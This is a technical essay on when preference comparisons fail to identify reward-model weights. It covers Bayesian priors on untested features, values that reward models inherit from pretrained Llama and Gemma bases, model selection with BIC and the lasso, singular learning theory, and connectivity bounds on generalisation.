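In a Bayesian analysis, we start with a prior distribution over the weights and update it using the likelihood. Weight decay with a penalty on squared weights gives the same best estimate as a normal prior centred on zero. The Bayesian analysis also gives the remaining uncertainty in each weight.

Bayesian calculations can always be done on an unidentifiable model if the prior is a proper probability distribution. Lindley was right about this when he wrote in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", a remark that San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) discuss. But Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, answers that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the distribution after seeing the data is identical to the prior.

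*What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models* (Gustafson, 2009) explains this by splitting the parameters into φ, which fully determines the distribution of the data, and ψ, which has no further effect on it. As data accumulate, the posterior for φ concentrates around its true value, but the distribution of ψ given φ stays equal to its prior at every sample size. In the example, φ is the pair of weights on correctness and brevity, and ψ is the weight on disclosure. If the prior treats the three weights as independent, even unlimited comparisons leave our beliefs about disclosure unchanged.

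If the prior correlates the weights, comparisons that test one feature can also change beliefs about the weight on an untested feature. Suppose a developer thinks that raters who value correct answers also tend to like specific detail, including private detail. The developer uses a normal prior in which each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The weights on correctness and disclosure have a correlation of 0.5, and neither is correlated with the weight on brevity. If the comparisons then show that the weight on correctness is 2, the expected weight on disclosure rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1, and its variance falls to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

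The developer now has a 95% interval for the disclosure weight, from −0.7 to 2.7, which excludes the true value of −3. No rater saw an answer that disclosed anything, so the whole change came from the assumed correlation, which made the developer more confident in a less accurate estimate. Poirier's uninformed quantity still exists, but in the less obvious form of the disclosure weight minus half the correctness weight, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75 before and after the data.

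The calculation can even make the comparisons look like direct evidence about the disclosure weight. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that data can become informative about an unidentified parameter when we average over the identified parameter, using its prior conditional on the unidentified one. In this example, a correctness weight of 2 is about 3,000 times as probable when the disclosure weight is +3 as when it is −3. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the prior, and with a prior correlation of −0.5 the same comparisons would favour −3 by the same factor.

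*The Bayesian Way* (2025) argues that many analysts overlook identifiability and report intervals for parameters that the data don't determine. Repeating the analysis with a different prior would be a useful precaution, because an interval that changes with the prior however much data we have reflects the prior.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Reward models for language tasks start from a pretrained language model rather than random weights. If a developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only the final linear layer, the argument about gradient descent applies exactly, with the network's internal representation as the list of features. Pretraining then determines which features exist and their scale. As the example with length showed, when several features explain the same choices, a feature with a larger scale tends to contribute more to the learned reward.

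Training usually changes the rest of the network too. Each comparison then moves the parameters along the difference between the gradients of the two answers' scores. Because the same parameters affect many properties of an answer, comparisons about correctness can also change how the model scores disclosure, even if no comparison tested disclosure.

A learned model can contain a feature that the comparisons never tested. A kind of pair that never appears in the data adds nothing to the training loss that Pukdee and colleagues analyse, whatever the network's design. Large networks also have many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, which Shirodkar describes as continuous families. We should therefore expect the starting point to influence which setting training reaches.

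Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for the influence of pretraining in 10 leading open-weight reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends".

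Across 27 positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of about 0.4). On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models. In one case, the same developer trained reward models on both Llama and Gemma with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

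A model might favour certain words whatever the question. To check for this, Christian and colleagues also asked about the worst thing ever, and the pattern for agency and communion reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values. The evidence for other values is weaker. Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did for both the best and the worst thing, which looks more like a preference for the words themselves.

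The same difference exists in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the words, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions. They also scored words by how much their probability rises from a Gemma model to a Llama model, giving less weight to words that neither model is likely to produce. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models.

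To see how comparisons affect this inheritance, the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the gap. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

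More comparisons narrow the gap, so these values are better described as weakly tested than untested. The experiment shows that the starting point matters, but it doesn't cleanly demonstrate a flat direction. The researchers trained the model with a version of Adam and with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small correction to it. Any weight decay on that correction would pull the model back towards its pretrained values instead of zero.

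The training method may matter as much as the amount of data. A large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons in another group's reward models, whose training objective included a term to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this term may also have preserved the base model's values, but say that more targeted experiments would be needed to test this.

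Even if the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models closed, the comparisons might not be the reason they agree. The base models presumably learned from much of the same public text, so the reward models could have inherited their agreement about a property. Comparing base models reveals only the inherited values on which they differ.

### When the starting point is right

Inherited values can still be good. People have written a great deal about why leaking private data is wrong, and a network pretrained on that text may well start with a low score for disclosure. That score would be a far better guess than zero, and a developer who erased it to keep the reward model neutral would probably make the model worse.

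*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) measures how much a good guess helps, using an HIV survey of 787 people. Of these, 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had no recorded result. Without an assumption about the missing results, even unlimited data of this kind would leave a range of possible infection rates. In the sample, the rate could be from 6.6%, if all 36 were negative, to 11.2%, if all were positive. If the results are missing at random, it is about 6.9%.

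Gustafson compared a prior that made no such assumption with one that gave the assumption a 50% chance of being true. The second prior reduced the typical error by 16% when averaged over situations in which the assumption held half the time, but increased it by 12% when averaged over situations in which the assumption never held. Both figures are for unlimited data. If the quantity were identifiable, either prior would eventually lead to the truth, but here the choice of prior affects the error no matter how much data is collected.

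The survey also shows how easily we could mistake a prior for a finding. The update raised the probability that results were missing at random from 50% to 79%, although the data contain no information about what the missing results were. The probability rose because the prior that didn't assume results were missing at random happened to treat a low rate of missing results as less likely than the other prior did, and the actual rate was under 5%.

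For the disclosure weight, we can rule out that side effect by comparing two priors with the same distribution for correctness and brevity. Under one prior, raters hate disclosure, and under the other they love it. Collecting more comparisons will not change the odds between the two priors.

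## When can models with different numbers of features not be told apart?

In the running example, a reward model can have two features, correctness and brevity, or a third as well, disclosure of private data. The two-feature model is the three-feature model with the disclosure weight fixed at zero, so statisticians call them nested. The larger model can always fit the comparisons at least as well as the smaller one. Whether the comparisons give evidence for either model depends on how disclosure varies within the pairs.

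Let θ stand for the weights on the k features of the smaller model, and w for the weight on the extra feature. If two options differ by Δ in the first k features and by δ in the extra one, the larger model predicts:

P(first option preferred) = σ(θ · Δ + wδ)

### When the fit is exactly equal

If the true value of w is zero, both models contain the true score function. With enough varied comparisons, the larger model's estimate of w approaches zero, and the two models' predictions converge for every possible pair, including pairs unlike any in the data.

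The models also fit equally well if δ is zero in every comparison, as it is for disclosure.

Finally, the extra feature's differences might always be the same linear combination of the other features' differences, so that δ = c · Δ for some fixed c. Then θ · Δ + wδ equals (θ + wc) · Δ, and the smaller model makes the same predictions with weights θ + wc. In the earlier example of sources and length, a model with only sources, weighted 1.5, fits the comparisons as well as any model with both.

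Only a true weight of zero makes the tie harmless. In the other two cases the models can disagree sharply about a new pair.

### Why the Bayes factor stays at 1

People often expect a Bayesian analysis to settle such ties in favour of the simpler model. The analysis compares two models using the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the whole record of choices under one model divided by its probability under the other. Each probability is an average over the prior for that model's parameters. The posterior odds between the models are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor.

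Suppose the extra feature never differs within a pair, and both models have the same prior π(θ) for the weights they share. The likelihood L depends only on θ, so the larger model's average is:

∫∫ L(θ) π(θ) π(w | θ) dw dθ = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ

The probability density over w integrates to 1, which leaves the smaller model's average. The Bayes factor is therefore exactly 1 for any number of comparisons.

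The usual penalty on complexity is missing here because it arises when data narrow down a model's parameters. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that in ordinary models, n observations narrow the plausible range for a parameter to a width of about 1/√n, so most of the prior was on values that fit badly. Each parameter therefore adds a penalty of about ½ log n, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. One nat changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. At n = 10,000, the penalty is 4.6 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of 100.

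If a feature often differs within pairs but raters don't care about it, the comparisons narrow its weight to a small range around zero, and the odds against including it grow roughly with √n. The plausible range for the disclosure weight never shrinks, so including it carries no penalty. A formula that penalized it anyway would give odds of 100 to 1 against the feature, although no comparison had tested it.

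The same argument applies to beliefs about how many features there are. Suppose a developer gives a probability of 50% to two features, 30% to three and 20% to four, and the two options in each pair always have the same value for the third feature and the same value for the fourth. These probabilities will not change after any number of comparisons.

When features always move together, the Bayes factor can shift a little before it levels off. If every weight has a standard normal prior, the total effect has a prior variance of 1 in the model with sources alone and 2 in the model with sources and length, where it is the sum of two weights. With unlimited comparisons, the Bayes factor approaches 1.24 in favour of two features if the true total is 1.5. If the true total is 0.5, it approaches 0.75, which slightly favours one feature. These values reflect the different priors on the total, so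 they are not evidence about length. A developer who gives the total the same prior in both models gets a Bayes factor of exactly 1.

### Models that leave the number of features open

The prior matters even more in models that don't fix the number of features. Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen (2006), in *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features*, built one for choices between options such as mobile phones. They started from elimination by aspects, a theory that Tversky published in 1972. Each option either has or lacks each feature, and every feature has a positive weight. For two options the rule is:

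P(A preferred to B) = (total weight of features only A has) / (total weight of features that only one of them has)

If only phone A has a long-lasting battery, with a weight of 2, and only phone B has a colour screen, with a weight of 1, people choose A two times in three. Earlier methods needed a list of features in advance. According to *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (2012), a later paper on the same kind of model, the 2006 method inferred the number of features, which options have them, and their weights together from the choices. It performed better than earlier models, including models with a fixed number of features and one that arranged the features in a tree.

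The method uses a prior called the Indian buffet process, which generates options one at a time. Each option gets some of the features that earlier options have, with popular features more likely, and a few new ones. In the simplest version, the expected number of features grows with the logarithm of the number of options. If the first option has three features on average, ten options have about nine between them and 1,000 options have about 22.

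Choices can correct this prior only where the features differ between options. A feature that every phone has cancels out of the rule, as it does in a difference vector. Choices may also fail to reveal whether one feature has been split into two. Suppose every phone with a large battery also has an efficient chip, and vice versa. If the battery has a weight of 1.5 and the chip a weight of 0.5, the two features predict the same choices as a single feature, long-lasting battery, with a weight of 2.

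*The convergent Indian buffet process* (2022) points out that standard versions of the Indian buffet process can produce many unnecessary features, and proposes a prior under which the distribution of the number of features converges as the number of options grows. This prior is sensible for someone who believes that people care about a limited number of things. But when features cancel or always occur together, a different prior only changes the number of features reported, and the predictions for the observed pairs can stay exactly the same.

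### How many comparisons a rare feature needs

A feature that differs in a few pairs is easier to detect, because it has some effect on the choices. We can calculate how many comparisons we need to detect that effect.

Suppose the smaller model gives the first option log-odds of z, and the extra feature changes the true log-odds to z + s, where s = wδ. Write y = 1 if the rater picks the first option and y = 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the choice under log-odds z is yz − A(z), where A(z) = log(1 + e^z). Averaged over the rater's choices, the larger model's advantage is:

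s σ(z + s) − A(z + s) + A(z)

For small s we can expand this. The slope of A is p = σ(z), and the slope of p is p(1 − p), so the first term is about sp + p(1 − p)s². The remaining terms come to about −sp − ½p(1 − p)s². Adding them gives:

information per comparison ≈ ½ p(1 − p)s²

For example, a feature might have a weight of 0.5 and differ by one unit in 1% of pairs. If the options in those pairs are otherwise evenly matched, p(1 − p) is ¼, and raters pick the option with the feature 62% of the time instead of 50%. Each such comparison provides about 0.03 nats, which averages to about 0.0003 nats per comparison over the whole dataset.

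A test of whether the weight is zero, at the usual 5% level, detects the feature if the estimated weight is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true weight must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The squared ratio of the weight to its standard error is n × 0.01 × ¼ × 0.5². Setting this equal to 2.8² gives n of about 12,600 comparisons, only 126 of which contain any information about the feature.

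| How often the feature differs | Other circumstances | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pairs | Otherwise even | 12,600 |
| 1% of pairs | One option already ahead by 3 | 69,500 |
| 1% of pairs | Correlation of 0.95 with a feature in the model | 129,000 |
| 0.01% of pairs | Otherwise even | 1.26 million |
| 0.01% of pairs | Correlation of 0.95 with a feature in the model | 12.9 million |

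The InstructGPT reward dataset had at most 1.19 million comparisons (33,000 rankings with up to 36 comparisons each). Even that many is too few to detect a feature that differs in only one pair in 10,000. The comparisons also contain less information than the same number of independent votes, because each ranking supplied many of them.

Lopsided pairs are uninformative because the better option nearly always wins. When one option is ahead by 3, raters prefer it 95% of the time, and p(1 − p) is 0.045, compared with 0.25 for an evenly matched pair.

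A feature already in the model can stand in for a missing one if the two are correlated. Suppose that when one answer cites more sources than the other, it is longer in 97.5% of pairs and shorter in 2.5%. If each difference is one unit, the correlation between the differences in sources and length is 0.95. Only the part of the extra feature that length doesn't predict helps to estimate its weight, so the number of comparisons needed is multiplied by 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3. Of the 129,000 comparisons in the table, about 1,290 differ in sources, and the conclusion rests largely on the roughly 32 of these in which the answer with more sources is shorter.

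### Choosing among many candidates

These figures assume that the developer already suspects a particular feature. If there were 1,000 irrelevant candidates, about 50 would pass a 5% test by chance. One way to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% is to raise the test's threshold from 1.96 to about 4.06 standard errors, which increases the number of comparisons needed from 12,600 to about 38,000.

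The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz proposed in 1978, subtracts ½ log n from a model's best log-likelihood for each parameter and selects the model with the highest result. So it selects a model with an extra feature over the model without it only if the feature raises the best log-likelihood by more than ½ log n. In large samples, this means that the feature's estimated weight must be more than √(log n) standard errors from zero.

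At 12,600 comparisons, BIC's threshold is 3.07 standard errors. BIC would include the feature from the example only about 39% of the time, although a 5% test detects it 80% of the time. BIC reaches 80% at about 26,000 comparisons. However, BIC includes an irrelevant feature only about 0.2% of the time at 12,600 comparisons, and that rate keeps falling as data accumulate, while the 5% test's rate stays at 5%.

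The threshold implies a minimum effect size. For a feature that differs by one unit in a fraction f of the pairs, all otherwise even, BIC is more likely than not to leave out any weight smaller than:

2√(log n / (fn))

With 100,000 comparisons, the minimum detectable weight is about 0.21 for a feature that differs in 1% of pairs and about 0.68 for one that differs in 0.1%. If BIC leaves a feature out, a developer should compare this minimum with the weight that would matter in practice, because a weight below the minimum would probably have gone undetected.

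BIC also becomes unworkable with many candidate features, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features from 1,000. The lasso, a common alternative, subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This sets many weights to exactly zero without searching every combination.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, calculate how much more accurate estimates can be if only k of d candidate features affect preferences. In general, the squared error of the best possible estimate from n comparisons shrinks in proportion to d/n. With only k relevant features, it shrinks in proportion to (k/n) log(d/k), and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. For ten relevant features out of 1,000, the factor multiplying 1/n falls from 1,000 to 46, so about 22 times fewer comparisons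 would give the same error if the constants in the two formulas were equal.

The estimator that achieves this error rate needs the impossible search. The lasso comes close, with a rate of (k/n) log d, if the features don't vary together too closely. Otherwise, it guarantees only √((k/n) log d). In experiments on synthetic data and on preference data for language models, methods that exploited sparsity beat standard reward-modelling methods.

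These bounds are useful for prediction on familiar pairs, but much less so for learning which features raters care about, because Yao and colleagues measure error as the average squared mistake in the score differences of the compared pairs. The disclosure weight adds nothing to that error, whatever its value. Their lower bound depends on the number of independent directions in which the compared pairs differ, even if the list of candidate features is much longer. Their bound for the ideal estimator assumes that any set of k to 2k features has linearly independent differences, which excludes features that never differ.

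To find the right features, each relevant weight must also exceed a minimum that shrinks roughly as √(log d / n), and no irrelevant feature can be too strongly correlated with the relevant ones. If sources and length have a correlation of 0.95, choosing the wrong one reduces accuracy on the compared pairs only slightly.

These worries also apply to consistent methods such as BIC. For any fixed set of tested weights, such a method eventually selects the right features, but the amount of data it needs depends on weights the developer doesn't know. Leeb and Pötscher warned in 2005 that consistent selection is therefore not uniformly reliable. At every sample size it performs badly for some true weights, and estimates made after selection can be badly wrong.

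In the sources and length example, suppose there are 100,000 comparisons, the two features differ in 1% of them, and the pairs are close to even. If both features are in the model, each weight has a standard error of about 0.2. BIC keeps a feature only if its estimated weight is more than 3.4 standard errors from zero, so if the true weight on length is 0.4, BIC drops length about 92% of the time. The weight on sources then absorbs most of the effect of length and is about 0.38 too high.

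The software calculates a 95% interval as if the selected model had been known in advance. This interval is only ±0.12 around that estimate, and it contains the true weight on sources at most 8% of the time. The interval from the model with both features is ±0.4 and contains the true weight 95% of the time.

More comparisons would fix this example, but the same problem would then occur with smaller weights. The threshold rises with the number of comparisons, from 3.4 standard errors at 100,000 to 4.0 at 10 million, so the worst mistakes get larger relative to the standard error.

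I would therefore keep a plausible feature in the model and report a wide interval. Dropping the feature simplifies the model but can make its intervals very misleading.

### When the model learns the feature itself

The sample-size calculations above are for fixed features. The mathematics changes when the features are also trained, because a redundant feature can then fit the data in more than one way.

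Consider a model that adds this learned feature to the score:

a tanh(bz)

Here z is a property of the answer, such as its length relative to the average. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The parameter b controls how steeply the feature responds to z, and a is the feature's weight. Suppose z often differs within pairs but raters don't care about it. The model can fit this with a equal to zero and any value of b, or with b equal to zero and any value of a. The correct parameters therefore form a cross in the plane of a and b.

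The Fisher information depends on how much small changes in the parameters affect the score difference. Changing b changes the score difference in proportion to a, so it has no effect at a = 0. The row and column for b in the Fisher information matrix are then zero, and the matrix's rank falls from two to one. At the centre of the cross, where a and b are both zero, the rank is zero.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information has full rank everywhere. Any other model is singular, and neural networks are prime examples.

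Including the disclosure weight makes the matrix rank-deficient at every parameter value, because the dataset lacks the pairs needed to identify that weight. In the tanh example, the dataset has the necessary pairs, and the matrix loses rank only where the learned feature has no effect.

If a feature differs in only 0.01% of pairs, more of the same comparisons will eventually determine its weight. The comparisons carry a small but nonzero amount of information about that weight, which makes it what Shirodkar, using an established term, calls a "sloppy" direction. Shirodkar contrasts sloppy directions with "dead" ones, along which the information falls to zero as the parameters approach the solution, as it does at the centre of the cross.

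### Why a redundant learned feature costs so little

The Bayesian penalty depends on how much of the parameter space fits almost as well as the truth. When b is small, a·tanh(bz) is approximately abz, so by the formula for information per comparison, the loss is roughly proportional to a²b². Levine uses this function as an example, with a and b each between −1 and 1.

On the square where a and b each range from −1 to 1, a regular loss such as a² + b² is below 0.0001 only in a small disc, which covers about 0.008% of the area. The loss a²b² is below 0.0001 in a band around the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which covers about 5.6%. A prior spread evenly over the square therefore puts about 700 times as much probability on near-optimal points in the second case.

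Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, described how quickly this volume shrinks as the tolerance ε does:

volume ≈ constant × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the disc has a coefficient of 1. The cross has a coefficient of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 2. Lau and colleagues interpret the coefficient as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time we halve an already small error, and the multiplicity adds a smaller correction.

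Watanabe's theorem turns these numbers into a penalty for data of size n:

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

At n = 10,000, the penalty for the redundant tanh feature is ½ × 9.21 − 2.22, or about 2.4 nats. Counting two parameters at ½ log n each gives 9.2 nats. These penalties correspond to odds against the redundant feature of about 11 to 1 and 10,000 to 1. The theorem omits a term that stays bounded as n grows but could amount to a few nats, so 11 to 1 shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the Bayes factor in a real dataset. The growth rate is more dependable. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million adds 1.9 nats to the singular penalty and 4.6 to the parameter-count penalty.

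The penalty for adding a feature can be even smaller if the model already contains z. With an existing term cz, the total for small b is approximately (c + ab)z − ab³z³/3. The weight c can compensate for ab, so the comparisons restrict the new feature only through the much smaller ab³, which gives the feature a learning coefficient of 1/6.

| Redundant feature, at n = 10,000 | Penalty from counting parameters | Leading Bayesian penalty |
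|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature that never differs within a pair | 4.6 nats | 0 |
| Fixed feature that differs, with a true weight of zero | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| a tanh(bz), where z differs but has no effect | 9.2 nats | 2.4 nats |
| a tanh(bz), where z is already in the model | 9.2 nats | 1.5 nats |
| a tanh(bz), where z never differs within a pair | 9.2 nats | 0 |

The zeros in the table are exact if the models share a prior for their common weights. The other Bayesian values leave out the bounded terms.

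Lau and colleagues developed a way to estimate the coefficient around a trained network by sampling nearby parameters and measuring how much the loss rises. They report that it was accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the theoretical values are known. They also trained an image classifier with different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum led to lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. The coefficient can therefore distinguish networks with similar training loss, but it doesn't identify the features they use. Whether the same pattern holds for reward models would need to be tested.

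This theory also does not directly describe how developers train networks. Watanabe's theorem concerns Bayesian averages over all parameters and assumes that some setting of the parameters matches the truth exactly. Levine describes it as an open question whether gradient descent favours the same solutions. He adds that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution does what its developers intended, since a shortcut that works only on the training distribution can also have a low coefficient.

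### More dimensions than the truth

Psychologists and educational testers face the same problem when they decide how many abilities a test measures. In an item response model, each person has a vector of unobserved abilities θ and answers an item correctly with probability σ(a · θ − b). The vector a contains the item's loadings, which measure how much the item depends on each ability, and b is the item's difficulty. In *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models*, Suzuki (2026) derives the exact rank of the Fisher information when the fitted model has more ability dimensions than the true model.

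For a test of 20 items that all depend on one ability, a one-dimensional model has 20 loadings and 20 difficulties, and the rank is 40. A three-dimensional model has 80 parameters, but the rank is still 40. Suzuki proves in general that extra dimensions add parameters without increasing the rank.

The model assumes that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, which is symmetric around zero, so reversing the sign of every loading on an unused dimension changes none of the response probabilities. The probabilities therefore have zero slope when those loadings are zero. Small loadings change the probabilities only through their squares, and the information about them grows at most with their fourth power. Detecting a small loading after halving it therefore takes at least about 16 times as many people, compared with four times as many for an ordinary weight.

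A model can lose rank even when it has the right number of dimensions. Suppose there are three items of zero difficulty and only the first depends on ability. Each of the eight patterns of right and wrong answers then has probability 1/8, however strongly the first item depends on ability. Suzuki shows that if each item depends on at most one dimension, each dimension needs at least three items to avoid this problem.

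Researchers often choose the number of dimensions with BIC or with AIC, which adds a fixed penalty per parameter. Suzuki's result means that the usual justification for both fails here. It doesn't provide a replacement, because the size of the correct penalty depends on the learning coefficients, and Suzuki leaves both these coefficients and the selection of dimensions to future work.

The result carries over to preferences most directly when raters disagree. Each comparison corresponds to an item, the difference vector to its loadings, and a rater's personal weights to the abilities. The probability that the rater prefers the first option then has the same form, with the average rater's score difference replacing the difficulty with its sign reversed. If many raters judge the same pairs, and the model estimates the loadings and the average score difference separately for each pair, the mathematics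 is identical, so a model with too many dimensions of disagreement will lose rank in the way Suzuki describes.

A reward model normally computes the average from the same features, which can break the symmetry. If raters like humour on average, a small humour feature shifts their choices in one direction, and its effect appears at first order. But if half of them like humour and half dislike it equally, the average shift is zero and the feature is much harder to detect.

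The standard reward model fits one score function for everybody, often to pairs that only one person judged. Such data don't show how different raters answer the same pairs, so we can't use them to infer the dimensions on which raters disagree, and Suzuki's rank formula doesn't apply. The tanh example is more relevant here, because its loss of rank comes from the learned feature itself and would occur even if every rater had the same preferences.

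## When does a learned model converge to the true preferences?

If the class of reward models a developer fits contains the true score function, more comparisons bring the fitted model closer to the truth on pairs like those in the data. Whether it also gets closer on other pairs depends on how different those pairs are and how flexible the class is.

### What the training loss measures

The usual training loss is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the rater's choice over the comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues show that this loss splits into a part that doesn't depend on the model and a part that measures the model's error.

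Take one pair, and say that raters prefer the first answer with probability p while the model predicts q. When the first answer wins, the loss is −log q, and when it loses, the loss is −log(1 − q). The average is:

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Its smallest possible value depends only on p, and a model reaches it by predicting q = p. Any other prediction adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

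KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Averaging over all pairs gives the decomposition:

expected loss = C + Z × (average of KL(p, q) over the comparison distribution)

C doesn't depend on the model, and Z is the share of comparisons in which the two answers differ, which is normally 1.

In the running example, raters prefer the correct, long answer to the wrong, brief one 82% of the time. Even the true weights have a loss of 0.475 nats on that pair, because the raters are inconsistent. So a loss well above zero doesn't mean training has failed.

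A wrong prediction adds to the average loss in proportion to how often its pair appears in the data. Raters choose a correct answer that discloses private data over a wrong one that doesn't 27% of the time, while a model that puts no weight on disclosure predicts 88%. The KL divergence between the two is large, about 1 nat. This error adds nothing to the loss if the data contain no such comparisons. If one comparison in 1,000 is like this, it adds 0.001, about as much as predicting 80% instead of 82% on every other comparison.

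This explains the earlier result that training recovers the raters' probabilities for almost every pair in the comparison distribution. If some model in the class matches the raters on every pair, its KL term is zero. Any other model with the same expected loss must also have a KL term of zero, so it can be wrong only on pairs whose total probability is zero. Pukdee and colleagues state the corollary for any preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but their proof also requires the class to contain a matching score function.

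If there are finitely many pairs, a guarantee for "almost every pair" covers every pair with a positive probability, even one in a billion. With unlimited data, a pair that rare still appears infinitely often.

A developer can make the Bradley–Terry part of the assumption true by controlling how the answer pairs are generated. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds if, for each prompt, one generator writes the winning answer and another independently writes the losing one. An answer's true score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the first generator's probability of writing it to the second's. If the first generator is correct 90% of the time and the second 50%, correct answers win 90% of the pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. But the learned model then converges to this log ratio, which may differ from people's preferences.

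### How far agreement on the data carries over

A developer also needs to know how wrong a model could be in use when it is nearly right on the comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues' measure of this is connectivity. Take two score functions f and g from the class. For any pair of answers, let D be the score difference under f minus the score difference under g. Then:

connectivity = smallest possible value of (average D² on the comparison distribution) / (average D² on the pairs in use)

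The minimum is over all choices of f and g that disagree somewhere in use. A connectivity of 0.01 means that two models in the class can disagree 100 times as much in use as on the training pairs, measured in squared score differences. (When the pairs in use consist of independently drawn answers, the paper's main definition divides by a variance instead, which doubles the value.)

In a linear model, f and g differ by some weight vector w, so D is w · Δ and its average square is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the average of ΔΔᵀ. Write Σ_P for this matrix on the comparison distribution and Σ_Q for the same matrix on the pairs in use. Connectivity is the smallest value of wᵀΣ_P w / wᵀΣ_Q w, which is the smallest eigenvalue of:

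Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2)

This is the covariance matrix of the training differences, after rescaling the features so that every direction varies equally in use. Its smallest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction that the comparisons test least.

Suppose the differences in number of sources and in length each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95 in training. The eigenvalues of the training matrix are then 1.95, for the two features rising together, and 0.05, for one rising while the other falls. If the two features vary independently in use, with the same variances, connectivity is 0.05. More pairs in which the longer answer has fewer sources would raise it, but more of the usual pairs would not.

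The definition also works when every option has its own score. Connectivity then depends on a graph in which the options are nodes and the edge between each pair is weighted by its share of the comparisons. Connectivity is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces, and it can be low even if the graph is connected. If raters compare ten answers only with their neighbours in a chain, connectivity is about 20 times lower than if they divide the same number of comparisons equally among all 45 pairs. In the chain, estimating how the first answer compares with the tenth requires adding up nine estimated differences, each with its own error.

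Connectivity enters the error bound as a divisor. With high probability, the mean squared error of the score differences in use is at most a constant times:

(complexity of the class + sampling error) / connectivity

Both terms in the numerator typically shrink as 1/√n, so if connectivity halves, the same guarantee requires about four times as many comparisons. If connectivity is zero, the bound is infinite and gives no guarantee. A better proof would not fix this for a linear model, because zero connectivity means that the parameters can change in some direction that leaves the likelihood the same but alters the model's predictions in use.

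Even with good connectivity, the bound is too loose to use for calculating a sample size. One of its constants depends on the largest score the class allows. If scores can range from −5 to 5, that constant alone multiplies the bound by about 22,000, because choices between options ten points apart provide almost no information.

An error in the estimated score difference can reverse the order of two answers only if it is larger than the true difference, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. An error of 1 cannot reverse the order when the true difference is 1.5, but an error of 0.2 can when the true difference is 0.1. Their accuracy bound therefore improves with larger margins as well as with better connectivity.

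They checked both effects in simulations with 16 items and a small neural network as the true score function. They varied connectivity by changing the quality of the losing answers from very poor to very good. Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, which makes sense because the measure describes the functions in the class that are hardest to tell apart, and the true function may not be one of them. Choosing the losing answers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

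### The test on four preference datasets

In the four-dataset test, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear layers on the frozen internal representations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A separate reward model supplied the labels for the UltraFeedback test pairs. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
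| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP came second despite having the highest connectivity, and it has the smallest margin. Connectivity doesn't explain the order of the two safety datasets either, since PKU-SafeRLHF did at least as well as HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity.

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a dataset needs both coverage and large margins. The table is consistent with that, but four datasets are a weak test of a two-factor explanation. The table also gives the margins of the learned scores, whereas the theorem concerns the margins of the true scores. All four models were tested on the same pairs and labels, so if those labels represent the truth, the true margins were identical for all four.

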